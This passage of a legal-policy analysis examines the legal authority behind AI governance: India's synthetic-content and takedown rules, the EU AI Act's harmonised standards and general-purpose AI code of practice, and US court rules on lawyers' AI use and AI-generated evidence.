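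That is a good answer for much of the labelling duty. Parliament let the government prescribe guidelines without listing what they could contain, and requiring a platform to label a realistic fake is a plausible form of due diligence. A label also restricts speech less than removal does. LiveLaw's *Balancing Urgency And Liberty* points out that the standard for checking users' declarations is unclear, but an unclear rule can still be within the ministry's power.

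The ministry's position is weaker against companies whose own software creates the content. Section 79 protects a company from liability for what other people post, so if a court holds a company responsible for a picture its image generator produced, the company may never have had immunity for that picture. Threatening to remove the immunity would then achieve little, and the ministry would need another provision to enforce a labelling duty.

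One route to immunity under section 79 also requires a platform not to select or modify the information it transmits. A platform that adds labels and searches for posts to remove might seem to do both. The ministry tried to solve this by providing that a platform does not lose its immunity by removing content under the rules, as Lexplosion's *MeitY notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment* reports. But a rule cannot change the Act, so platforms can rely on this assurance only if a court reads section 79 the same way.

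The three-hour deadline has some support in the text, since Parliament required platforms to remove content "expeditiously" without setting a time limit. The more serious dispute is about the notices that trigger the deadline. X argues that section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses its immunity and does not authorise officials to order removals. In its view, the government can do that only under section 69A, with the safeguards in the 2009 rules.

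A judge of the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge over Sahyog, the government's online portal for sending removal notices, in September 2025, and X appealed. The case began before the 2026 amendments, but if X wins on appeal, the government would lose much of its basis for using notices to require removal, whether the deadline is three hours or 36.

X's argument fits the structure of the Act well. Parliament would have had little reason to limit the grounds for blocking and require a procedure in section 69A if any authorised official could get the same result with a notice under section 79. The government can reply that a platform is still free to keep the post up and defend it in court, but that freedom may mean little in practice to a large platform with only three hours to assess each notice.

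### Cases still pending

No court appears to have ruled on whether the synthetic-content rules exceed the Act. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed four Karnataka and Bombay High Court cases about Sahyog and removal notices, including X's appeal and a second case by Kamra. The government wants the Supreme Court to hear them all, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. In September the Supreme Court stayed a Gujarat High Court case seeking more regulation of deepfakes, according to Business Standard's *SC stays Gujarat HC proceedings on PIL seeking regulation of deepfakes* (2026).

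New challenges to automated blocking reached the Delhi High Court in November. On 19 November the court asked for responses to a petition by the legal news site LiveLaw (2026), which wants Meta to restore two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings. An official of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of an opposition party, has also challenged Rule 4(4), the provision on automated tools. According to Jha, in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court*, the official alleges that Meta used opposition leader Rahul Gandhi's name and photograph to find posts to block, including birthday wishes and a wedding invitation.

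Rule 4(4) requires tools that find content "exactly identical" to something already restricted. If Meta blocked unrelated posts because they contained Gandhi's picture, it may have done more than the rule required. The court could then order Meta to restore the posts without deciding whether the ministry had the power to make the rule.

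## European technical standards and the EU code of practice

Unlike India, the European Union has a law written for AI. The AI Act of 2024 regulates high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, and the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Many of its requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its provider must look for harmful biases in its data and take appropriate measures against them. The Act leaves much of the detail to private standards bodies and outside experts, and critics doubt that these groups have the authority to settle some of the questions.

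### Who fills in the details

Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write most European technical standards. Their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. If they write a standard at the European Commission's request and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

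Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate. Article 56 provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models, helps others draw up the codes.

| Instrument | Author | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | Presumption of conformity once the Commission has cited it |
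| Common specification | The Commission | Presumption of conformity; a company that departs from it must justify an equivalent solution |
| Code of practice | Outside experts, with developers and others taking part | Developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but it gives no presumption |
| Guidelines | The Commission | An explanation of how the Commission reads the Act |

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with no power to suspend an EU law, but legislators gave their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for uses such as hiring moved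 by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

CEN and CENELEC published the first standard for the AI Act in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its systems in line with the law, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month.

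The citation may not create a presumption of conformity with the duty to have a quality management system, though the doubt is small. Article 40 gives the presumption for requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and that duty is in Section 3. The 2026 amendments refer to a presumption covering both sections, so legislators evidently thought it applied, but they did not amend the sentence that creates it.

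### The Meroni limits

In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, ran a scheme to even out the cost of scrap metal. Its executive, the High Authority, let two private-law bodies run the scheme's finances. An Italian steelmaker challenged a demand for payment, and the Court of Justice annulled the demand in *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958). The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can check their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate a wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

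The Court applied this limit less strictly in *United Kingdom v. Parliament and Council* (2014). To protect financial stability, EU legislators had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The British government argued that *Meroni* forbade such discretion. The Court upheld the power because the legislation set conditions for using it and courts could review ESMA's decisions. It also noted that EU legislators had created ESMA as a public body, whereas the bodies in *Meroni* were private. CEN and CENELEC are private too, so the ruling is of limited help to them.

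*James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016) made it harder for defenders of the standards system to argue that *Meroni* is irrelevant because a standard is a voluntary technical document and not a law. A builder had to repair a Dublin youth centre because the crushed stone beneath its floors contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The builder sued the supplier, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that it could do so because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it.

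If a harmonised standard is part of EU law, the body that writes it is plainly doing more than giving advice. But the Court held that such standards are part of EU law partly because the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, and *Meroni* requires that kind of supervision. No EU court appears to have struck down a harmonised standard for breaching the *Meroni* limits. A challenge would probably depend on how closely the Commission had supervised the standard and how much policy the standards body had made.

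### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies earn money by selling their documents. For instance, DIN (2026) offered the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. A large developer could easily afford this, but a job applicant who wants to know what the law requires of a hiring system might need to buy several standards.

Two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v. Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It reasoned that these standards are part of EU law, that people need to be able to find out what the law requires, and that this public interest outweighed the commercial one.

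The Court's ruling lets people ask the Commission for access to standards that have legal effect, but it is less useful to someone who wants to influence a draft. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard, and it did not order the standards bodies to put everything online.

### Whether engineers are deciding questions of rights

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing the standards for the AI Act. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. Only 9% of the representatives the group counted came from civil society. The objection is that such a committee may be fit to decide how to test software but has no mandate to decide how much discrimination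 the law tolerates.

Some outside organisations can comment on draft standards, but only national standards bodies can vote on them. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that can comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation and a network of national equality bodies. The consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

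Standards are voluntary, as defenders of the system point out, and a company can show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. But departing from a standard can be expensive. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor. Most companies will probably follow the standard even if they disagree with it.

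The Commission's control is a better answer. It decides what to request, and under its draft standardisation request for the Act, it will assess each finished document before citing it. Its officials also take part in JTC 21's work, according to a letter from the European Ombudsman's inquiry *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, opened that inquiry after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. Anjinho (2025), who holds the post, questioned the Commission about its monitoring and asked to inspect its documents. The decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration. It concluded that standards receive "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission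 approves them, and suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. The decision does not settle whether the system satisfies *Meroni*, because an ombudsman judges how well an institution behaves and cannot annul its acts. It is still good evidence that the Commission does not approve standards automatically.

Legislators anticipated this danger in Article 41, which includes as one ground for common specifications that the relevant standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". But the Commission can use the article only if it has not cited a standard covering the same requirements and does not expect to do so within a reasonable period. If it later decides that a cited standard is too weak on discrimination, it will probably have to withdraw the citation before it can write a replacement.

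The complaint that standards bodies are exceeding their mandate is so far mostly about documents that do not exist yet. EN 18286 sets out the procedures a company should have, which is ordinary work for a standards body. Choosing a reliable way to measure a system's errors is also mainly a technical task, but deciding how many more errors one group of people should have to accept than another requires a value judgment.

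### An error limit for hiring software

A future standard could limit the gap between groups in how often a hiring system wrongly rejects qualified applicants to five percentage points. If a company's system rejected 100 of 1,000 qualified men and 140 of 1,000 qualified women in testing, its error rates would be 10% and 14%. The gap would be four points, so the system would pass.

A second system wrongly rejects 1% of the men and 5% of the women. It passes with the same gap, although a qualified woman is five times as likely as a qualified man to lose her chance of the job. If the committee had limited the ratio between the two rates to 1.25, both systems would have failed. The Act does not contain either number or say which measure to use. (A company also needs data about applicants to run such a test. The 2026 amendments let it process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct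 bias, under strict conditions.)

In this example, the committee would have chosen the number, national standards bodies would have voted for it, and the Commission would have given it legal effect by citing the standard. Citing the standard makes the Commission legally responsible. But if the Commission had requested only a standard on bias, without any criteria for an acceptable gap, it would have left a policy decision to a private body and approved it afterwards. *Meroni* gives some support to a challenge on that ground. The Commission could avoid the problem by choosing the limit itself, after public consultation, and asking the committee to work out how to test for it.

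Governments have the clearest right to object. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the general law on standards, lets a member state or the European Parliament tell the Commission that a harmonised standard does not meet the legal requirements. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. A member state can also ask the EU courts to annul the Commission's decision. Germany did so over standards for wood flooring and sports surfaces, but lost in 2019 and again on appeal in 2020.

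A rejected applicant would find it much harder to bring a challenge. A private person can challenge an EU act addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and, in most cases, individually. The Commission could argue that citing the standard does not itself affect the applicant, because the company was free to ignore the standard.

The applicant would do better to sue the employer for discrimination. The presumption of conformity covers the AI Act's requirements but not the EU's separate laws on equal treatment at work, so passing the test would not be a complete defence. The employer might still cite the standard as evidence that it acted reasonably. The applicant could then ask the national judge to refer a question about the standard to the Court of Justice, as the Irish court did in *James Elliott*.

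A company that thinks the limit is too strict can decline to use the standard and defend its own approach, but the people the limit protects have no similar option.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to the general law on standards. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four, clarify when it can use common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute. Clarifying the use of common specifications could make it easier for the Commission to make a decision like the one on hiring itself, instead of leaving it to the committee. Letting other organisations contribute could increase the number of private bodies whose choices the Commission has to supervise.

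### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. For now, developers can use a code of practice, which independent experts prepared with contributions from developers, academics and campaign groups. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) lists the code's three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks". The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the US Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule.

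A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to write a framework explaining how it will identify, measure and reduce serious risks. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must define in advance the level of risk it will accept, and hold back or restrict a model whose risk exceeds that level. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, give the AI Office a report on each model and report serious incidents.

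Commitment 8 covers the developer's internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people given these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The developer must also promote "a healthy risk culture".

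### Meta's objection

Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. He did not identify the measures in his post.

The code's promise about risk culture may go beyond the Act. For models with systemic risks, Article 55 requires developers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but it does not mention company culture. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to reduce the risk that a model will produce infringing material, while the Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law.

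Neither example goes very far beyond the Act. Article 56 calls for codes to cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks, a broad description. Managing a risk normally includes assigning responsibility for it, and a policy for complying with copyright law could reasonably deal with what a model produces. Legislators also wanted codes to be more detailed than the Act, or there would have been little reason to have them.

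The European Commission's main answer was that the code is voluntary. A company that considers it excessive can decline to sign and still sell its models in the EU. On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an assessment that the code was an adequate way for developers to show compliance. It told developers that signing would bring less paperwork and more predictability, because the Commission would focus on whether signatories followed the code.

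That answers a claim that the code's drafters imposed duties without authority. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the Commission will treat the code as the real measure of compliance. If the Commission fined Meta solely because it had no programme on risk culture, Meta would have a fairly strong argument that the Act doesn't require one.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among the first signatories. Anthropic also signed, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed as of January 2026, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

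### What companies outside the code must show

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, test models and demand corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

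Under Article 53, a developer that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". No harmonised standards exist yet, so a company that does not follow the code, such as Meta, has to make its own case. It could submit its safety framework, test results and security measures, and explain how they satisfy each duty in the Act. These do not have to match the code point by point, but the code is the obvious benchmark for officials to use.

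Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, although the Commission can no longer approve one. Until 2026 the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, as Mishcon de Reya sets out. The Digital Omnibus removed that power because codes have "limited legal effect". Read literally, Article 53 might now require even signatories to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. A court would be unlikely to accept this reading, because the same article lets developers rely on codes and the amending regulation explains that an assessment of adequacy is enough.

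The Commission can still question companies that sign the code of practice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Whether a court could annul the code or the guidelines

The EU courts can annul an act of an EU institution only if it is intended to have legal effects on others, and the treaty expressly excludes recommendations and opinions. The code is hard to challenge because outside experts wrote it and it does not bind anyone who has not signed it. Formal approval by the Commission would have been much easier to challenge, but legislators removed that step, which also weakened the code.

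The Commission's own guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, come closer to exceeding its mandate. The Act defines such a model partly by its "significant generality" and sets no minimum amount of computation. The guidelines suggest that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate text, speech, images or video. They also suggest that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

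Judges consider a document's effect rather than its title. In *France v. Commission* (1997), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission "communication" on pension funds because it imposed new obligations that the treaty did not contain. But in *Belgium v. Commission* (2018), the Court refused to review a recommendation on online gambling because the Commission had not intended it to be binding. The guidelines look more like the recommendation. The Commission calls its figures indicative and accepts that only the Court can give a final interpretation of the Act. In any case, the deadline of about two months for a direct challenge passed in 2025.

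Non-binding EU guidelines can be challenged indirectly, through a national court. In *Fédération bancaire française v. ACPR* (2021), French banks objected to guidelines from the European Banking Authority. The Court of Justice held that nobody could seek their annulment directly because they were not binding, but that a national court could ask it whether the authority had exceeded its powers. The Court went on to uphold the guidelines.

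A developer would more likely wait until the Commission ordered it to do something or fined it. It could challenge the order or fine in the General Court, which has full power to cancel or change a fine. The developer could argue that the Commission had relied on a number in the guidelines, or a promise in the code, that has no basis in the Act. The judges would compare the Commission's decision with the Act. If the Commission uses its separate power to replace an inadequate code with binding common rules, developers will have a legal act to challenge.

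### NIST and the adoption of future standards

The nearest American equivalent to these documents is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department. Congress had told NIST to develop a voluntary framework. NIST cannot make companies follow it, and those that do get no general presumption that they comply with federal law.

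A legislature can give such a document legal effect. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the "most recent version" of the generative AI profile, which applies NIST's framework to models that produce text and images. The company can instead substantially comply with another nationally or internationally recognised framework, which could include standards from private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

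The US Constitution limits delegation to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected particularly to giving companies power over their competitors, a concern that also arises when professions regulate themselves. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company's financial projections for a telephone subsidy fund, because the agency kept the final decision. The European Commission defends harmonised standards with much the same argument.

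State constitutions set their own limits on delegating power to private bodies. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a delegation that gave a private farmers' foundation too much power to tax cotton growers for a pest-control programme. The AI law gives private bodies much less power, since it offers companies a defence and does not require them to follow any framework.

A law that adopts whatever version of a document is latest raises a further problem, because legislators cannot know what future versions will contain. In *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a law that required electrical wiring to follow a private association's code. It thought that legislators who wanted the code's rules to be law should enact them. Other courts have been more tolerant, particularly when the document comes from a public agency such as NIST.

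Still, the content can change for reasons unrelated to Texas. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. If NIST makes a similar change to its generative AI profile, the conditions of the Texas defence will change without a vote in the Texas legislature. When federal agencies write an outside standard into a regulation, they avoid this because the rules limit them to the edition they have approved. The European Commission likewise cited the 2026 edition of EN 18286, so a revised edition will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it too.

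## Court rules on lawyers' use of AI and on AI evidence

Courts decide whether other bodies have exceeded their powers, but their own power to make rules is also limited. Since 2023, dozens of US federal judges have ordered lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. A federal appeals court proposed a similar rule in 2023 and dropped it the next year. A national rule on evidence produced by AI, written by a committee of judges and lawyers, was still a draft in early December 2026.

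### Where courts get the power

Federal courts have four main sources of power over procedure:

| Power | Who uses it | Procedure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules Enabling Act of 1934 | The Supreme Court, for all federal trial and appeals courts | Committee drafts, public comment and a period in which Congress can intervene | A rule may not "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right" |
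| 28 U.S.C. 2071 and Civil Rule 83(a), on local rules | A majority of a trial court's judges | Public notice and comment | A local rule must be consistent with federal statutes and national rules, and must not duplicate them |
| Civil Rule 83(b), on individual judges | One judge | No public comment, but no penalty without actual notice in the particular case | An order must be consistent with federal law, national rules and local rules |
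| Inherent power | Any judge, over conduct in a case | Notice and a hearing before a sanction | The judge must respond reasonably to a problem and may not contradict a statute or rule |

National rules take years to adopt. In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended final approval of a change to the hearsay rule. The change then went through a second committee and the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body. Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent it to Congress on 8 April 2026, and it was due to take effect on 1 December unless Congress stopped it.

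The Supreme Court has never struck down a national rule for exceeding the Rules Enabling Act. In *Sibbach v. Wilson* (1941), it upheld a rule that let judges order medical examinations, because the rule really regulated procedure. Local rules are more vulnerable. A trial court in San Francisco changed its local rule so it could broadcast a trial about same-sex marriage to other courthouses. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2010), the Supreme Court blocked the broadcast by five votes to four, because the trial court had probably given the public too little time to comment on the change.

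A court's inherent power comes from its need to control its own proceedings. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court relied on this power to uphold an order that a businessman pay nearly $1 million in legal fees for acting in bad faith, even though existing rules covered some of his conduct.

State supreme courts often have wider powers. Pennsylvania's constitution lets its Supreme Court make rules for all the state's courts and lawyers, and suspends any statute that conflicts with those rules. *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* (Couloumbis, 2026) reports that a committee advising the court on AI is considering rules to keep "inaccurate, misleading, or fabricated information" out of filings. The Illinois Supreme Court, by contrast, adopted a policy, effective January 2025, that allowed lawyers to use AI and told courts not to require them to disclose that use in pleadings.

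### The standing orders

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury case against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. While that case was in the news, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first well-known standing order on AI, which applied to all cases before him.

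Starr required everyone appearing in his court to file a certificate attesting either that generative AI would not draft any part of their filings, or that a human would check any language it drafted against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. He said he would strike the filings of anyone who did not provide the certificate.

Other judges issued different orders. Judge Michael Baylson in Philadelphia required lawyers to disclose whether they had used AI "in any way" to prepare a filing and to certify that they had verified every citation. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade required lawyers to identify the program they had used and the passages it had drafted. Judge Michael Newman in Ohio banned the use of AI to prepare filings, except for search engines.

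Suppose a lawyer writes a brief, asks a chatbot to shorten one paragraph and then checks every citation. Starr's certificate would cover this. Baylson would require the lawyer to disclose the chatbot's use, and Vaden would also require the lawyer to identify the paragraph. The lawyer would have broken the rules in Newman's court, even if the brief was accurate.

### Whether one judge can impose such a duty

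The main objection concerning authority is that a standing order works much like a local rule, because it applies to every case before a judge, but skips public comment. Section 2071 requires notice and comment for any rule a trial court makes, and forbids trial courts to make rules any other way. Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown made a related argument in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023). They thought the orders unnecessary and inconsistent with one another, and preferred that courts act through local rules after public comment.

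The defence rests on Rule 83(b), which lets a judge "regulate practice in any manner consistent with" federal law and the relevant rules. Judges have long used standing orders to set page limits and deadlines, and requiring a certificate about citations is a similar way to manage filings. The Supreme Court adopted Rule 83(b) under the Rules Enabling Act, so a judge who stays within it is using a power the national rules provide. But if an order appears only on the court's website, a judge can't punish a lawyer for not following it unless the lawyer had actual notice in the particular case, for example from a copy of the order.

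A second objection is that the orders conflict with national rules. Civil Rule 11 already makes anyone who signs a filing responsible for it. The signer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that evidence supports the factual claims or probably will. A lawyer who cites an invented case without looking it up has not made a reasonable inquiry, whether the case came from a chatbot or a colleague.

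Rule 11 does not require lawyers to disclose how they wrote a document, and it provides that a pleading does not normally need a sworn statement. Starr's certificate adds to Rule 11 by requiring a promise in advance and prescribing how to check the text. This extra duty does not necessarily conflict with the rule, since a lawyer can easily comply with both. Vaden's order is more likely to create a conflict, because identifying the passages AI drafted could reveal how a lawyer prepared the case, and the rules on disclosing evidence partly protect that information.

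The orders on checking citations are therefore probably lawful if lawyers receive notice. Newman's ban is harder to defend, because it forbids using AI even when the filing is accurate. His exception for search engines has also become hard to apply, because search results now include AI-written answers. No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether an AI standing order exceeds a judge's power.

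Courts can avoid the dispute about public comment by adopting a local rule, as the Northern District of Texas did in 2024. Its rule requires lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page. But a local rule must not duplicate a national one, while Rule 83(b) does not place that restriction on individual judges. So a certificate requirement that merely repeated Rule 11 would be easier to challenge as a local rule than as a standing order.

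Other judges rely on the existing rules. Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June 2026 that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, did not plan to issue standing orders on AI, but that lawyers who cited nonexistent cases should expect sanctions, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*.

### The Fifth Circuit's proposal

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to propose a rule on generative AI. The rule would have required anyone filing a document to certify either that no generative AI program had helped draft it or that a human had checked the accuracy of all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis. The court could have struck the document and punished the signer for a material misrepresentation.

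The Fifth Circuit used the proper procedure. The national rules for appeals require a court to put general directions to lawyers in a local rule, so its judges could not have used a standing order as Starr did. The court published its proposed rule and took comments until 4 January 2024.

Most of the lawyers who commented opposed the rule. They argued that existing duties already covered fabricated citations and that a special certificate would discourage people from using helpful tools. They also thought it would be hard to tell which products counted, since companies were adding generative AI to ordinary research and writing software. These objections were mainly about whether the rule was needed, how burdensome it was and what it covered. Lawyers could also have used the complaint about duplication to challenge the court's authority, because appeals courts may not adopt local rules that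 duplicate national ones either. That challenge would have been fairly weak, as the appellate rules have no close equivalent of Rule 11.

While the Fifth Circuit was considering the comments, the Second Circuit referred a lawyer to its disciplinary panel for citing a case invented by ChatGPT. The court said in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that a licensed lawyer did not need a special rule to know that filings must be accurate.

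In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit decided not to adopt its proposed rule on lawyers' use of AI "at this time". It reminded lawyers that they must check their filings and that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct. It did not suggest that it lacked the power to make the rule, so it can propose one again.

### Proposed Rule of Evidence 707

Unlike standing orders, which deal with what lawyers write, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 deals with what a jury may see. Suppose a police officer runs a picture from a shop's security camera through facial-recognition software, which identifies the defendant. If a scientist testified that the faces matched, the judge would apply Rule 702, the reliability test for expert witnesses. But the officer only "pressed the button", as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) put it, and may not know how the software works. It is unclear whether Rule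 702 applies to the officer's testimony.

The committee's draft would have closed that gap. It covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to the same conclusion from a human witness. The judge could admit the evidence only if the party offering it showed that it was more likely than not to meet Rule 702's four requirements:

- it will help the judge or jury decide the case;
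- it is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

For the facial-recognition match, the judge might ask whether the developer had tested the software on similarly blurred pictures, and whether its training data included enough people who resembled the defendant. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

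The committee took comments from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026 and held two hearings. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, it counted three as supporting the draft outright, 27 as supporting it with changes and 27 as opposing it. Above the Law noted that class-action plaintiffs' lawyers and companies' in-house lawyers, who usually disagree, both objected at the January hearing.

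### What the critics objected to

No objector in the committee's May 2026 report disputed the Supreme Court's power to make such a rule. The Rules Enabling Act expressly covers rules of evidence, and judges have screened expert testimony for reliability for decades. The closest thing to an objection about authority came from a lawyer in Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), who argued that AI output is not testimony and raised the division of responsibility between judges and juries. But excluding unreliable AI output is much the same job for a judge as excluding unreliable expert testimony.

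Many critics attacked the definition. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours limited government, pointed out that "machine-generated evidence" could literally include a computer printout. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected that the committee's examples of simple instruments included a mercury thermometer, which does not generate evidence by machine. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested the term "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

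Others worried that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert whom the other side could question. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". That is a good answer, since the draft would have added a test where there might otherwise be none, but the reply does not help an opponent who has to challenge the software in front of a jury. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* raised this difficulty again before the committee's autumn meeting.

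The Justice Department was concerned about Rule 707's practical effects because many tools that prosecutors already use combine AI with other technology, and it was unclear which of them the rule would cover. The department preferred to have no such rule and thought judges could manage with their existing powers.

The department said the problem had not yet appeared in court, but federal public defenders said they were already seeing this kind of evidence. They distinguished software that copies a phone's contents from software that analyses those contents to work out who the owner's main contacts are. The defenders are better placed to notice the problem because such evidence is used against their clients. A lack of reported rulings may only mean that nobody objected.

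The committee accepted many of the suggestions. Its revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and takes the term's definition from a 2020 Act of Congress. It drops the exemption for simple instruments, requires notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain to the judge why the system is reliable. In exceptional cases, other proof would be enough, such as convincing validation studies.

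### Where the evidence rules stood in late 2026

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to delay publishing the revised draft and to discuss it with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn. Bloomberg Law calculated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

The committee was also holding back a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). At present, a party can usually get a recording admitted by calling a witness who recognises the people in it. Under the draft, if an opponent produced enough evidence that generative AI had fabricated the recording, the party offering it would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not genuine. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. The committee treated this as a reason to wait, although the figure could not include fakes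 that nobody had challenged.

The committee heard from experts on deepfakes when it met in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an OpenAI lawyer told the committee she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in the future.

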